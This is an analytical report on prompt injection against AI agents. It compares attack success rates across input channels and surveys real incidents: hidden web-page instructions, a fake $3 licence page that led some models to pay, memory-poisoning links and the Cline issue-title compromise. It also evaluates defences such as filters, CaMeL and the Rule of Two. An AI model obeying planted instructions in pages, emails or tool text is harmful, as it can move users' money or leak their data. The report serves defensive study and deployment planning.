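The table's 9.26% attack success rate for Fable 5.1 in the first coding test mostly describes an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If a classifier detects a request that might involve hacking or biological weapons, Anthropic's software passes it to an older model. Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses in this test, and its attack success rate was 9.77%. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

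The pattern was the same with the stronger attacker. About 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, which accounted for every successful attack. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a success. In browsing, Opus 4.8 took over in roughly 120 attempts, judging from the published percentages, and 20 of these succeeded, or about one in six. Of the roughly 920 attempts in which Fable 5.1 remained the model in use, 8 succeeded, or just under 1%.

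Fable 5.1 appears much more resistant in these figures than the model that takes over when the classifier hands off a request, but the comparison isn't fair. The requests handed over may tend to be those with the most aggressive attack texts. The attacks may also work better against the older model, because Gray Swan trained the older coding attacker against earlier Claude models and the browser attacks came from tests on Opus 4.7. In the competition-based benchmark, Opus 4.8 was no weaker than Fable 5.1: attacks succeeded in one of 1,653 runs on Opus 4.8 and four of 5,471 on Fable 5.1.

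A deployer's exposure to injection depends on the whole system, including which model answers. If a team uses Fable 5.1 for security-related programming, Opus 4.8 would often answer instead, so a test of Fable 5.1 alone wouldn't show how well the team's system resists injection. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

### What repeated attempts change

If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

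P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If attempts are independent, an attack with a 1% success rate per attempt has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 200. A low rate per attempt is therefore much less reassuring when the attacker can keep trying.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, in which strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. With p = 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The first prediction is close, but the second is far too high because attacks succeed within a few attempts in some scenarios and never succeed in others.

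Sonnet 5's result against the older coding attacker shows the same thing more clearly. With 0.3% of attempts succeeding, the formula predicts at least one success in about 45% of scenarios after 200 attempts, or 18 of the 40. The attacker succeeded in 7. Those 7 scenarios contained all of the roughly 24 successful attempts, so they would be the sensible place to look for a fix, but the average rate per attempt doesn't show this concentration.

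A safeguard's apparent benefit also depends on which success rate is measured. Against the stronger coding attacker, the probes cut the success rate of single attempts on Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the number of scenarios in which the attacker eventually succeeded fell only from 38 to 36. The probes would therefore help a lot against an attacker who gets one attempt but very little against one who gets 200. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the target system in such detail and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Deployers can further improve the chance of detection by recording flagged attempts and acting on them.

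An attacker can also try the same attack on many victims, as in the card's example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. If each agent had an independent 0.1% chance of obeying the email, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. In practice the agents' responses would not be independent, because they may all run on the same model and read the same text. The email might fail everywhere or succeed in a large share of the inboxes, so the average number of victims would understate the worst case.

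Two figures for the same number of attempts may not be comparable if the benchmark or test setup has changed. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time on Gray Swan's benchmark. The later card for Fable 5.1 gives 4.8% for Opus 5, also within 15 attempts. By then the benchmark had nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks, and the test included the switch to older models. The Decoder also reported a rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. On the newer set of 110, attackers succeeded in seven scenarios without safeguards and in none with them. Zero successes in 110 scenarios is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3% of similar scenarios.

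Comparisons between developers need the same care. On the enlarged benchmark, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had an attack success rate of 1.0% within 15 attempts. The most resistant model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%, and most others had rates between 24% and 53%. However, Anthropic notes that Gray Swan tested the other companies' models through their public services, with whatever safeguards those include. Other developers have not always published comparable figures. VentureBeat reported that an outside test had found GPT-5.2, now an old model, far easier to manipulate over several turns than in one, and that OpenAI's system card for it had no equivalent data.

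### Pasted text

Claude Opus 5.5, released later in September 2026, shows that a model can score well when tested by product setting and still be weak in one input channel. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation in the card, but is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that resistance improved for web pages and tools but worsened for text that staff paste in themselves. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, also includes pasted text in user messages among the differences from Opus 5.

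This pattern fits the findings of Sehwag and colleagues, who found Claude Opus 4.7 far easier to attack through user messages than through tool outputs. A company that upgraded to Opus 5.5 because of its results on web pages could therefore become less safe if its staff often paste emails or documents into the chat. Letting the agent open such material with a tool would keep a stranger's text out of the user's message, at least where the application labels tool outputs separately.

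## Attacks observed outside the laboratory

Web scans, security companies' logs and incident reports can show which input channels real attackers write to and how often. Experiments can't show this because they start with the attack text already in place. However, the scans, logs and reports cover some channels much better than others.

### Instructions on public web pages

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of the public web archive Common Crawl, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They reviewed the 27,860 matches, because many came from tutorials and articles about the subject, and found 12,075 real instructions to AI systems on 9,676 pages. Adding results from two search engines for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 instructions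 on 11,722 pages.

In Common Crawl, that is about one page in 124,000. An agent that read a thousand random pages a day would encounter one roughly every four months. But agents don't browse at random, and an attacker whose page tops the results for a particular search can reach many of the agents that run that search.

The table shows what the instructions were for. Some had more than one aim.

| Aim | Instructions | Hosts |
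|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Exposing AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Many of these instructions come from website owners who want to keep scrapers away. Site operators were responsible for about 80% of the instructions, and visitors' comments and posts for only 1.4%. In laboratory tests, the attacker is more often a stranger who has planted text on somebody else's site. The number of hosts is a poor guide to the number of people involved, since a single template appeared on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts.

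About 70% of the instructions were in parts of a page that browsers don't display. More than half were in HTTP headers, the information a server sends along with a page, which a model receives only if the application passes it on. Khodayari and colleagues gave 100 of the affected pages to 13 models in four formats and asked for a summary. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% when the page had been reduced to plain text, which removes the signs that a passage was hidden, and 0.2% when the model was given the server's raw response. However, a quarter of the raw-response runs ended in errors because the input was too long for the model, which partly explains the lower rate.

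In April 2026, Google reported on several monthly editions of the same archive. It searched for known phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the matches and had people check the results. Most of the instructions it found were pranks, attempts to deter AI agents, or search engine optimisation. The few attempts at theft or destruction were unsophisticated. Google found 32% more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025, but it published no counts, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands.

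### What security companies detect

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports a higher share of destructive attacks than the study by Khodayari and colleagues. In Unit 42's logs, 14.2% of injections aimed to destroy data. The closest category in the study by Khodayari and colleagues, commands meant to damage a system, contains 157 of 15,387 instructions, or 1%. The two sources also differ on concealment. Visible text was Unit 42's most common delivery method, at 37.8%, whereas Khodayari and colleagues could confirm only 236 visible instructions. Unit 42 does not report how many pages its percentages are based on, so it is hard to tell whether its customers' traffic differs from the wider web or the two teams searched for different things.

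Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* reports that the detection rate for long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of observed prompts, while the rate for short ones stayed roughly level. Check Point interprets this as growth in indirect prompt injection, because long prompts often contain web pages, documents or tool outputs. That is plausible, but users also paste long documents, so length doesn't identify the channel. False alarms could also account for much of such a low rate. A detector that wrongly flagged one in 200 harmless prompts would show a rate of about 0.5% even if there were no attacks.

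Attackers' apparent goals also depend on where a company looks. The most common goal in the attacks that Check Point reviewed in late 2025 was to extract the system prompt, but only nine of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web tried to do so.

### A web page that asks for a payment

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a report by the security company Zscaler that the press covered in July 2026, describes two live campaigns. In one, a website posed as documentation for a Python library and used hidden text to tell AI agents that they could fix an error by buying a $3 licence. Anyone can register a domain and publish such a page, but it can cost the victim money only if the agent can make payments.

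Zscaler did not identify any agent that had paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but SC Media reported that the payments didn't match the small amount the site requested. Even a matching payment could have come from a person, because the page offered the same fake licence to human visitors.

Zscaler then tested the page on its own agent, which had a payment tool, no spending limit and no real money. Four of 26 models paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The second campaign used a fake copy of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Two models rated it as genuine in some conditions, but no model did when it also had the official site for comparison. These are laboratory results obtained with a real attacker's text, although Zscaler describes them as "measurable real-world impact".

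### A GitHub issue title

The compromise of Cline, an AI coding tool, reached real victims. Its developers used an AI bot to sort issues (problem reports) on the software-hosting site GitHub, where anyone with an account could write an issue title. According to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), a hostile title could be combined with ordinary weaknesses in Cline's automated build system. The attacker obtained a token for publishing Cline on npm, a public library of software packages.

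On February 17, 2026, the attacker used the token to release an altered version of Cline that also installed the agent OpenClaw on the user's machine. It stayed available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of 4,000 downloads, but the number of machines may be lower because one machine can download a package repeatedly. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) states that the release contained no malicious code and that OpenClaw is a legitimate project. Still, the release gave an agent full access to users' systems without their consent, and the attacker could have used the same token to release something much more harmful.

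The release came eight days after a security researcher published the flaw. But *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* dates the theft of the token to January 27, after the attacker found the researcher's public test code. If that date is right, the attacker held a working token for three weeks before using it.

A bot that could only add labels to issues would have been unlikely to give an attacker the publishing token, even if it had followed every malicious instruction in an issue title.

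### Links that write to memory

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were using "Summarize with AI" buttons to plant advertising in assistants' memories. Each button opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

This route uses two channels. The text arrives as a user message, which models generally follow more readily than tool output, and is then stored in memory. The company only needs a visitor to click and does not need access to the assistant.

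Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 distinct prompts of this kind among the AI-related links it saw in email traffic. They came from 31 companies, all of them real businesses rather than criminals. Microsoft didn't publish how many links it examined, and a count of distinct prompts doesn't show how many people clicked. Microsoft also didn't measure harm, and its examples of a ruined business and an unsafe children's game are hypothetical. The effect varied between assistants, and some previously reported behaviours no longer worked.

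### Demonstrations and tools for sale

Many widely reported "attacks" on agents are researchers' demonstrations, which prove that an attack is possible but can't show that criminals use it. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, covers four from July 2026. In one, Manifold Security showed that a browser extension could fake a user's click and make Claude for Chrome read the user's email. Check Point describes a controlled test in which a calendar invitation led Perplexity's Comet browser to give up saved passwords.

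Some disclosed flaws can be exploited without manipulating a model. Check Point found that a settings file in a shared project could run an attacker's command as soon as someone opened the project in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Claude Code no longer has this flaw. Measuring an attack success rate would not have revealed it, because the command ran without any decision by the model.

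Criminals are at least preparing to use more channels. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* found sellers on closed forums offering tools that put injections into emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. Some calendars add an invitation before the recipient accepts it, so an assistant could read the text without any action by the user. Proofpoint had not yet seen attackers use hidden-text injection regularly or on a large scale. It suspects they have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well.

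### Biases in field data

Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the instructions try to replace the model's task, but many of their search phrases were orders to ignore earlier instructions, so this result follows partly from the search method. The search would probably miss text that presents the attacker's goal as a necessary step in the user's task, as the template used by Sakib and colleagues did. Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound, partly because the search could miss text that was disguised or not in English.

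Public pages are much easier to scan than private mailboxes, company files or assistants' memories, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media. Finding most attacks on web pages therefore doesn't show that attackers prefer the web to email.

Many of the companies that publish these figures sell protection against the attacks they describe. Unit 42's article, for instance, lists several Palo Alto Networks products. This is a reason to pay more attention to the counts than to words such as "weaponized", though it doesn't make the numbers wrong. Proofpoint's statement that attackers have mostly not moved to AI targets is more persuasive because the company would benefit from saying the opposite.

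The reports also overlap, so adding their totals would count some attacks twice. Check Point cites the 15,300 instructions from the study by Khodayari and colleagues as evidence for the trend it reports, and one shoe-selling site appears in both Unit 42's and Zscaler's lists.

Finally, most of these figures count attempts, and a detected attempt may never have reached an agent. Unit 42 found a scam advertisement with 24 injections intended to get it past an AI reviewer, but knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a working review system. The figures may also miss successful attacks. Cline's attacker installed a visible program on other people's machines, but an attack that forwarded a single email might never be discovered.

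### Comparison with laboratory results

In the field, as in the laboratory, models obey only a small share of the crude instructions on ordinary web pages. Khodayari and colleagues measured a rate of 1.6%, and developers also report low rates for browsing. But most instructions found outside the laboratory are simple, so these rates provide little evidence about what a capable attacker could achieve.

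Zscaler's result for Gemini 3 Flash fits the laboratory findings less well. In the paired experiment by Sakib and colleagues, the model followed only 8.8% of the instructions in tool outputs, yet it made the payment on Zscaler's fake documentation page. The page presented the payment as the solution to a coding problem, so it suited the agent's task better than a fixed template would. This suggests that the laboratory rate could be a poor guide to attacks written for a particular task, but it doesn't overturn that rate, because Zscaler reports only whether each model failed, not how often.

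There is too little evidence on tool descriptions to compare their risk with that of other channels. Check Point reports self-spreading malware that adds MCP servers to victims' coding tools, so attackers can control a source of tool descriptions. However, the harm it describes is stolen keys, which ordinary malicious code can take without misleading a model. None of these reports documents a real victim whose agent followed a poisoned description.

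Memory attacks are clearly under way. Those Microsoft observed used links to put text in the user's own message, while most experiments planted it in emails, documents or tool outputs. Write rates measured in the laboratory for poisoned emails may therefore be a poor guide to the rates for poisoned links.

The largest gap in the field data is in email. Criminals can now buy tools for planting instructions in emails, but none of these sources reports how many hostile instructions arrive in private mailboxes or how often an agent reads one. Without those two figures, the data can't show whether email is a more dangerous channel than the web.

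## Choosing which channels to defend first

Neither the laboratory tests nor the field reports give deployers a ready-made order for protecting channels. The order would matter less if a defence built for one channel also protected the others. Three studies tested defences on more than one channel, and in all three the protection was uneven across channels.

### Defences tested on several channels

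Sakib and colleagues tested three defences from AgentDojo on three models in the banking suite. They placed the same attack text either in a tool's output or in its description. One defence repeats the user's request later in the context. Another, called spotlighting, puts markers around tool outputs to show the model that they are data. The third, a tool filter, inspects the tools' specifications and withholds some tools from the model. The table gives the results in per cent.

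| Defence | Attack success, tool outputs | Attack success, tool descriptions | Utility without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 | 51.1 | 64.6 |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4 | 54.6 | 72.9 |
| Spotlighting | 17.4 | 53.9 | 68.8 |
| Tool filter | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.1 |

A deployer who tested only tool outputs would overestimate the protection gained by repeating the request. In that channel, it cut successful attacks by more than two-fifths, and the agents completed more of their legitimate tasks. But it didn't make attacks through tool descriptions any less successful, so the worst-channel risk stayed above 50%.

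The small increases for tool descriptions don't show that the defences did harm. The published percentages are consistent with about 140 attempts each, so the rise from 51.1% to 54.6% is about five extra successes. By the same estimate, spotlighting stopped one attack through tool outputs, the channel it was meant to protect. Sakib and colleagues describe both methods as substantially reducing attacks through tool outputs, but only the repeated request did so.

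They attribute the gap to timing: both methods change text that arrives while the agent is working, but tool descriptions are already in the context by then. The tool filter acts before the model has read the descriptions, so it can protect both channels. However, agents completed less than half as many tasks with the filter. An agent that lacks the tools for its job is hard to hijack, so the two zeros are little evidence of whether a deployer could get the same protection while keeping the agent useful.

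In the experiment that followed a marker through two agents, Wang tested four defences: a keyword filter on memory writes, a second language model that inspects the agent's outgoing queries, markers around tool results, and all three combined. With GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, none stopped any attack that came through a poisoned tool output or the agents' shared memory. The markers around tool results lowered GPT-4o-mini's task success from 63% to 50%.

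Wang blames a mismatch in which each defence watches a different place from the one where the attack enters. This explanation is convincing for the query inspector, since the attack arrived in incoming results. It is also convincing for the memory filter in one scenario, where Wang put the poisoned record into memory before the session began, so the filter never saw it.

In the other two cases, the defence seems to have been in the right place but failed anyway. The paper describes the markers as going around tool results, where the attack text was. When two agents shared a memory, the first agent wrote the poisoned summary itself, so the filter had a chance to catch it. The same memory filter did work with PDFs, blocking all six attacks on DeepSeek, which had followed every such attack without the filter.

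These samples are tiny. Wang reports eight runs per combination, which would total 128 if a combination means one model, scenario and defence, but the paper counts only 80 attacked runs with a defence. The defences were also simple imitations of the published methods. The experiment is good evidence that a defence can fail completely in a channel its user assumed it covered, but we can't infer much from it about how well full implementations would perform.

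Sehwag and colleagues avoided the mismatch by adapting their two defences to the channels under attack. Their prompt guard scans both tool outputs and user messages, and deletes only the suspicious segments so that a useful answer can remain. Their tool filter leaves the agent only the tools the task seems to need, and always keeps the one for asking the user questions. The table shows the effect on two models, again in per cent.

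| Model and defence | Attack success, tool outputs | Attack success, user messages | Attack success, clarification replies | Utility, full request | Utility, after a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash, none | 2.2 | 84.5 | 35.7 | 92.6 | 55.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, prompt guard | 1.5 | 30.1 | 27.0 | 66.3 | 24.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, tool filter | 0.3 | 59.9 | 23.9 | 69.5 | 49.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, none | 1.1 | 74.7 | 24.3 | 95.6 | 78.7 |
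| Gemini-3.1-Pro, prompt guard | 0.1 | 30.4 | 12.3 | 67.4 | 43.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, tool filter | 0.0 | 54.7 | 19.3 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

On Gemini-3-Flash, the prompt guard removed about 64% of the successful attacks in user messages but only 24% of those in clarification replies. Sehwag and colleagues point out that a reply often mixes the answer the agent needs with the attacker's instruction, which makes the two hard to separate. For replies, the tool filter was the better defence on Gemini-3-Flash and the prompt guard was better on Gemini-3.1-Pro, although both models come from Google.

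Both defences greatly reduce task completion. Gemini-3-Flash's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by 26 percentage points with the prompt guard and by more than half after a clarifying question. Some of the apparent protection may come from the agent getting less done. Whether a defence is worth using depends on which channels an attacker can reach. If attackers could write only to tool outputs, a deployer of Gemini-3-Flash who used the prompt guard would lose those 26 points to lower the attack success rate from 2.2% to 1.5%.

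### What the published guidance looks at first

The main guidance for deployers starts from the source of the text, the private data the agent can access, or the actions it can take, rather than from attack success rates.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, has one list for LLM applications and another for agentic ones. As David C notes, the LLM list ranks prompt injection first, but that ranking covers every channel at once, so it can't help a deployer choose between them. The same list includes excessive agency, which means giving an application more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires. This entry directs deployers' attention to the actions an application can take. The agentic list includes memory poisoning as a separate risk. Both lists rank kinds of failure by expert opinion of their importance, not by measured rates.

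The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still writing its guidance on agents. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called for comments in *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), the most frequent requests included giving agents the fewest permissions they need, enforcing policy through fixed rules, and matching human oversight to the level of risk. Most of these requests concern actions. They reflect what companies and other respondents want from NIST, and their popularity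 is not based on experiments.

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a project page updated in October 2026, lists planned security controls for single agents and groups of agents, but the only draft on the page is an outline for predictive AI. (The title uses "Super Intelligence" because a September executive order told federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence".) On November 9, NIST released a draft report focused on attacks on agents, Hamin's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), with comments open until December 18 (NIST, 2026). The draft classifies attacks by features such as the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and a deployer can use these categories to describe who could write to a channel. The draft's stated aim is to provide a common vocabulary for later standards.

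In a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C expects no complete fix for a language model, and so advises designers to put more effort into deterministic safeguards on the model's actions than into keeping hostile text away from it.

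The post passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A model reading a stranger's email, for example, should have only the tools the deployer would give that stranger. David C also recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts, and suggests that a language model may be a bad choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. The post argues from how these models work and reports no trial of the rule.

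Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, looks at combinations. An attacker can steal data from an agent that has

- access to private data;
- exposure to content that an attacker could control;
- a way to send information out.

Removing any one of these prevents the theft. The ability to send data out is easy to overlook, because an agent can leak data by loading an image from a web address or showing the user a link to click. A single connection can also provide all three. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which could read issues written by strangers, open private code and publish changes.

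Willison's evidence is a list of products in which researchers had found this kind of vulnerability since 2023, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Slack and Claude's iOS app. He says the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route data could leave by. The list is strong evidence that the trifecta keeps producing vulnerabilities, but it doesn't show how often an attack would succeed. The trifecta also covers only data theft, so an agent that can pay refunds but can't send private information anywhere would pass the test and could still lose money.

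Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and closes that gap. It names three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs;
- B: the agent can access sensitive systems or private data;
- C: the agent can change something or communicate externally.

Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two, an agent should have at most two of three properties in a session: it processes untrusted input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. If a job needs all three, a person should supervise the agent, or another reliable check should take the person's place. Meta applies the rule to an email assistant, which starts with all three properties. The developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, run it in a test environment without real data, or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked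 the draft.

An agent may also change configuration partway through a task. It could search the web, then lose its ability to communicate externally, and only then open internal systems. The order matters because hostile text from the web may still be in the context when the agent reaches the private data.

Meta writes that the rule reduces the severity of the risk "deterministically". That is correct for any ability the agent has truly lost, and needs no experiment to confirm. An agent without a payment tool can't make a payment, whatever it reads. However, the limit of two is a rule of thumb. Meta illustrates the rule with hypothetical agents and doesn't compare real agents that follow it with others that don't. It also concedes that a user may approve a warning without thinking, and that the rule is hard to apply to background jobs that nobody is watching.

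OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises deployers to trace the path from low-trust text to a consequential effect, and then to find the independent boundary that limits the effect. It also asks them to identify the agent's "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome it can produce before somebody or something else has to make a decision. In one example, repository text tells a coding agent to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. Fixed repository policies should block both actions, and the agent should be able to propose a change but not merge it.

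OpenAI's guide comes close to ranking channels when it calls tools and resources the "highest potential vector for prompt injection and data loss", but it gives no figures to support this. The experiments contradict the claim as a general rule about how readily models follow instructions from different channels, since some models, such as GPT-5.4, follow those in tool descriptions far more often than those in tool outputs. The claim may still be right about exposure, because connected applications hold much of the text that outsiders can write.

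### Filtering the text or limiting the actions

This guidance reflects a disagreement about where effort helps most. One approach is to train models to resist injections and add filters that catch hostile text in each channel. The other is to assume that some hostile text will get through and limit what it can make the system do.

Training has clearly worked in some channels. Six of the ten models in ASPI obeyed at most 2.2% of the instructions in tool outputs during normal work, with no added defence. OpenAI's specially trained GPT-5-Mini and Anthropic's safeguarded browser agent each stopped every attack in one of its developer's own tests. Training is attractive because a resistant model can keep all its tools and work without interruption. Training also helps against harm that no permission system can prevent, such as a false statement in a summary.

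Claude Code has an auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether to allow the agent's commands. Developers trust the classifier enough to let it replace some human approvals. Anthropic made this mode the default for its Pro, Max and Team plans, as Willison noted in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*.

Success with training or filtering in one channel, or against one set of attacks, is a poor predictor of success in the next. *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Wang cites, reports that adaptive attacks broke all twelve of the defences it examined, usually with success rates above 90%. Willison is deeply suspicious of products that promise to catch, say, 95% of attacks, and calls that a failing grade in web security. An attacker who can keep trying may eventually find an attack in the remaining 5%.

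In August 2026, Willison described a case where auto mode's classifier let a malware process start and then blocked the command Claude issued to stop it. A reader objected that this wasn't a classic prompt injection because the model hadn't followed instructions from the website. Willison agreed, but the case is still relevant to whether to rely on a classifier. He concluded that agents at risk of attack should run only in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted network access and no passwords or keys within reach.

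CaMeL is the best-known design for limiting what untrusted text can trigger. David C describes this 2025 work by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on preventing prompt injection through design. CaMeL splits the job between two models. The first receives the user's request but none of the untrusted data, and writes a short program that lists the tool calls. The second has no tools and extracts values, such as a date or an account number, from the untrusted text. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks fixed rules before every tool call.

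Suppose a user asks the assistant to pay the invoice in Dana's latest email. The program will find the email, extract the amount and the account number, and make one payment. An instruction hidden in the email can't add a second payment, because the model that wrote the program had no access to the email. The email can still supply a false account number, but a rule can block payment to any account that appears only in an email unless the user confirms it.

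In AgentDojo, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That is a smaller loss than the prompt guard caused in ASPI, though the models and tasks differed. CaMeL's main advantage over a filter is that its guarantee doesn't depend on how persuasive the hostile text is.

The design requires someone to write rules, and rules that ask for confirmation too often will teach users to click without reading. It is poorly suited to work that can't be planned in advance, such as a request to do whatever is on a shared to-do list. It also has to trust tool descriptions, because the planning model needs to know which tools exist, so a poisoned description could still influence the plan. Willison points out that designs for application developers don't help people who connect tools from different sources themselves.

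Removing tools is a cruder way to limit actions, and it may not be enough. In ASPI, Gemini-3-Flash with the tool filter still carried out 59.9% of the attacks in user messages. If the user's task involves a payment, the payment tool has to stay, and an attacker can use it too. CaMeL can allow one payment and refuse another because its rules check each call and where its arguments came from.

David C recommends combining the approaches and treating limits on actions as the more important part. That priority seems right for payments, deletions and disclosures, which are hard to undo. A limit enforced by ordinary code works equally well regardless of the attacker's skill, whereas filters have done badly against attackers who adapt. An assistant that only answers questions may have few actions to limit, in which case most of the available protection is resistance to hostile text.

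### A support assistant that can pay refunds

A hypothetical furniture shop uses an assistant to handle customer complaints. The assistant reads customers' emails with a tool, chats with customers on the website, searches help pages, and looks up orders. It tracks parcels through a delivery firm's tool and keeps notes for future conversations. It can send emails and pay refunds of up to £300 to any bank account without asking anyone.

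Suppose the shop tests its model and finds that the model follows 1% of the instructions planted in emails and 40% of those planted in tool descriptions. On those results alone, the delivery firm's tool description looks like the obvious channel to defend first.

The published questions lead to a different conclusion. One is what the assistant can do before another decision is necessary. It can give away £300 or send out a customer's details, whichever channel an attack uses, because one model reads everything and can use all the tools. The potential harm is therefore the same for every channel, but the channels differ on the next question, which is who can write to each one.

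| Channel | Who can write to it | When the model reads it | A limit that doesn't rely on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, read with a tool | Anyone | When a complaint arrives | No refund tool while the model reads them |
| Chat messages | Any customer, including text they paste | In every chat | Identity comes from the login, not from the chat |
| Memory notes | The assistant, using emails and chats | In later conversations | Notes can't change payment details |
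| Delivery firm's tool description | The firm, or someone who has broken into it | In every conversation | The shop approves the text and blocks later changes |
| Help pages | Staff | When a search returns them | Only staff accounts can edit them |
| System prompt | The shop's developers | In every conversation | A second developer reviews each change |

Email is the first channel to defend, despite the 1% success rate, because a stranger can send as many messages as the shop will accept without an account or inside access. If each hostile email had an independent 1% chance of producing a refund, 300 emails would have a 95% chance of producing at least one. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, but a text that worked once could also work repeatedly.

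The delivery firm's description is more dangerous than email once an attacker controls it, because it reaches every conversation. But the attacker would first have to compromise a known supplier, so this channel comes second in importance. The shop can deal with most of the problem in an afternoon by saving the approved description and refusing any new version until somebody has read it. It has no reason to leave this channel open while work on email continues, and may well finish this fix first.

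A filter would be a weak first defense for email because the model already ignores 99% of the planted instructions, and a guard that deleted suspicious passages might also delete genuine complaints. The rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of the writer implies that a stranger who can't issue a refund shouldn't be able to trigger one by email. The shop could let a model without tools read each message and fill in a form with an order number and a reason. Ordinary code would check that the order exists, send any refund only to the card that paid for it, and pass larger amounts to staff. An attacker could still get a false reason onto the form, but could no longer choose who gets the money.

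Besides the refund problem, the assistant could leak private data, because it still has all three parts of Willison's trifecta: private data, strangers' emails and a way to send messages. The shop can't stop reading customers' emails, and an assistant with no access to orders would be nearly useless, so the shop has to limit what the assistant can see and send. It could let the assistant see only the orders of the customer whose case is open, and reply only to the address on file, with no images or links that the model has composed.

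OpenAI's guide has a similar example, an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. A human reviewer can stop a bad reply from going out, but can't undo the agent's access to sensitive records or prevent disclosure by another route. The shop should therefore restrict the lookup as well as the message.

Memory comes next because it can carry a stranger's text into later conversations. The limit on payment details covers the worst case. For everything else, the shop could measure how often hostile text gets into the notes and how often the assistant acts on it afterwards.

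Channel tests still help with decisions like these, and they could point to an easy design change. If the shop used a model like GPT-5.4, which in ASPI obeyed most attack instructions in user messages but none in tool outputs, keeping emails out of the user's message could protect it more than any filter it could buy. The shop should repeat the tests whenever it changes models, and it should test a new defence on every channel in the table, not only the one it was built for.

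The shop has no published rates on which to base its other choices. The £300 limit reflects how much it is willing to lose. The tool description has low priority because the shop guesses that a break-in at the delivery firm is unlikely, and none of the field reports gives a figure. Human approval is the least certain part of the plan, because Meta warns that people may approve requests blindly and none of the guidance gives a rate. The shop can measure this for its own staff by adding a few false refund requests to the approval queue each month and counting how many they reject.
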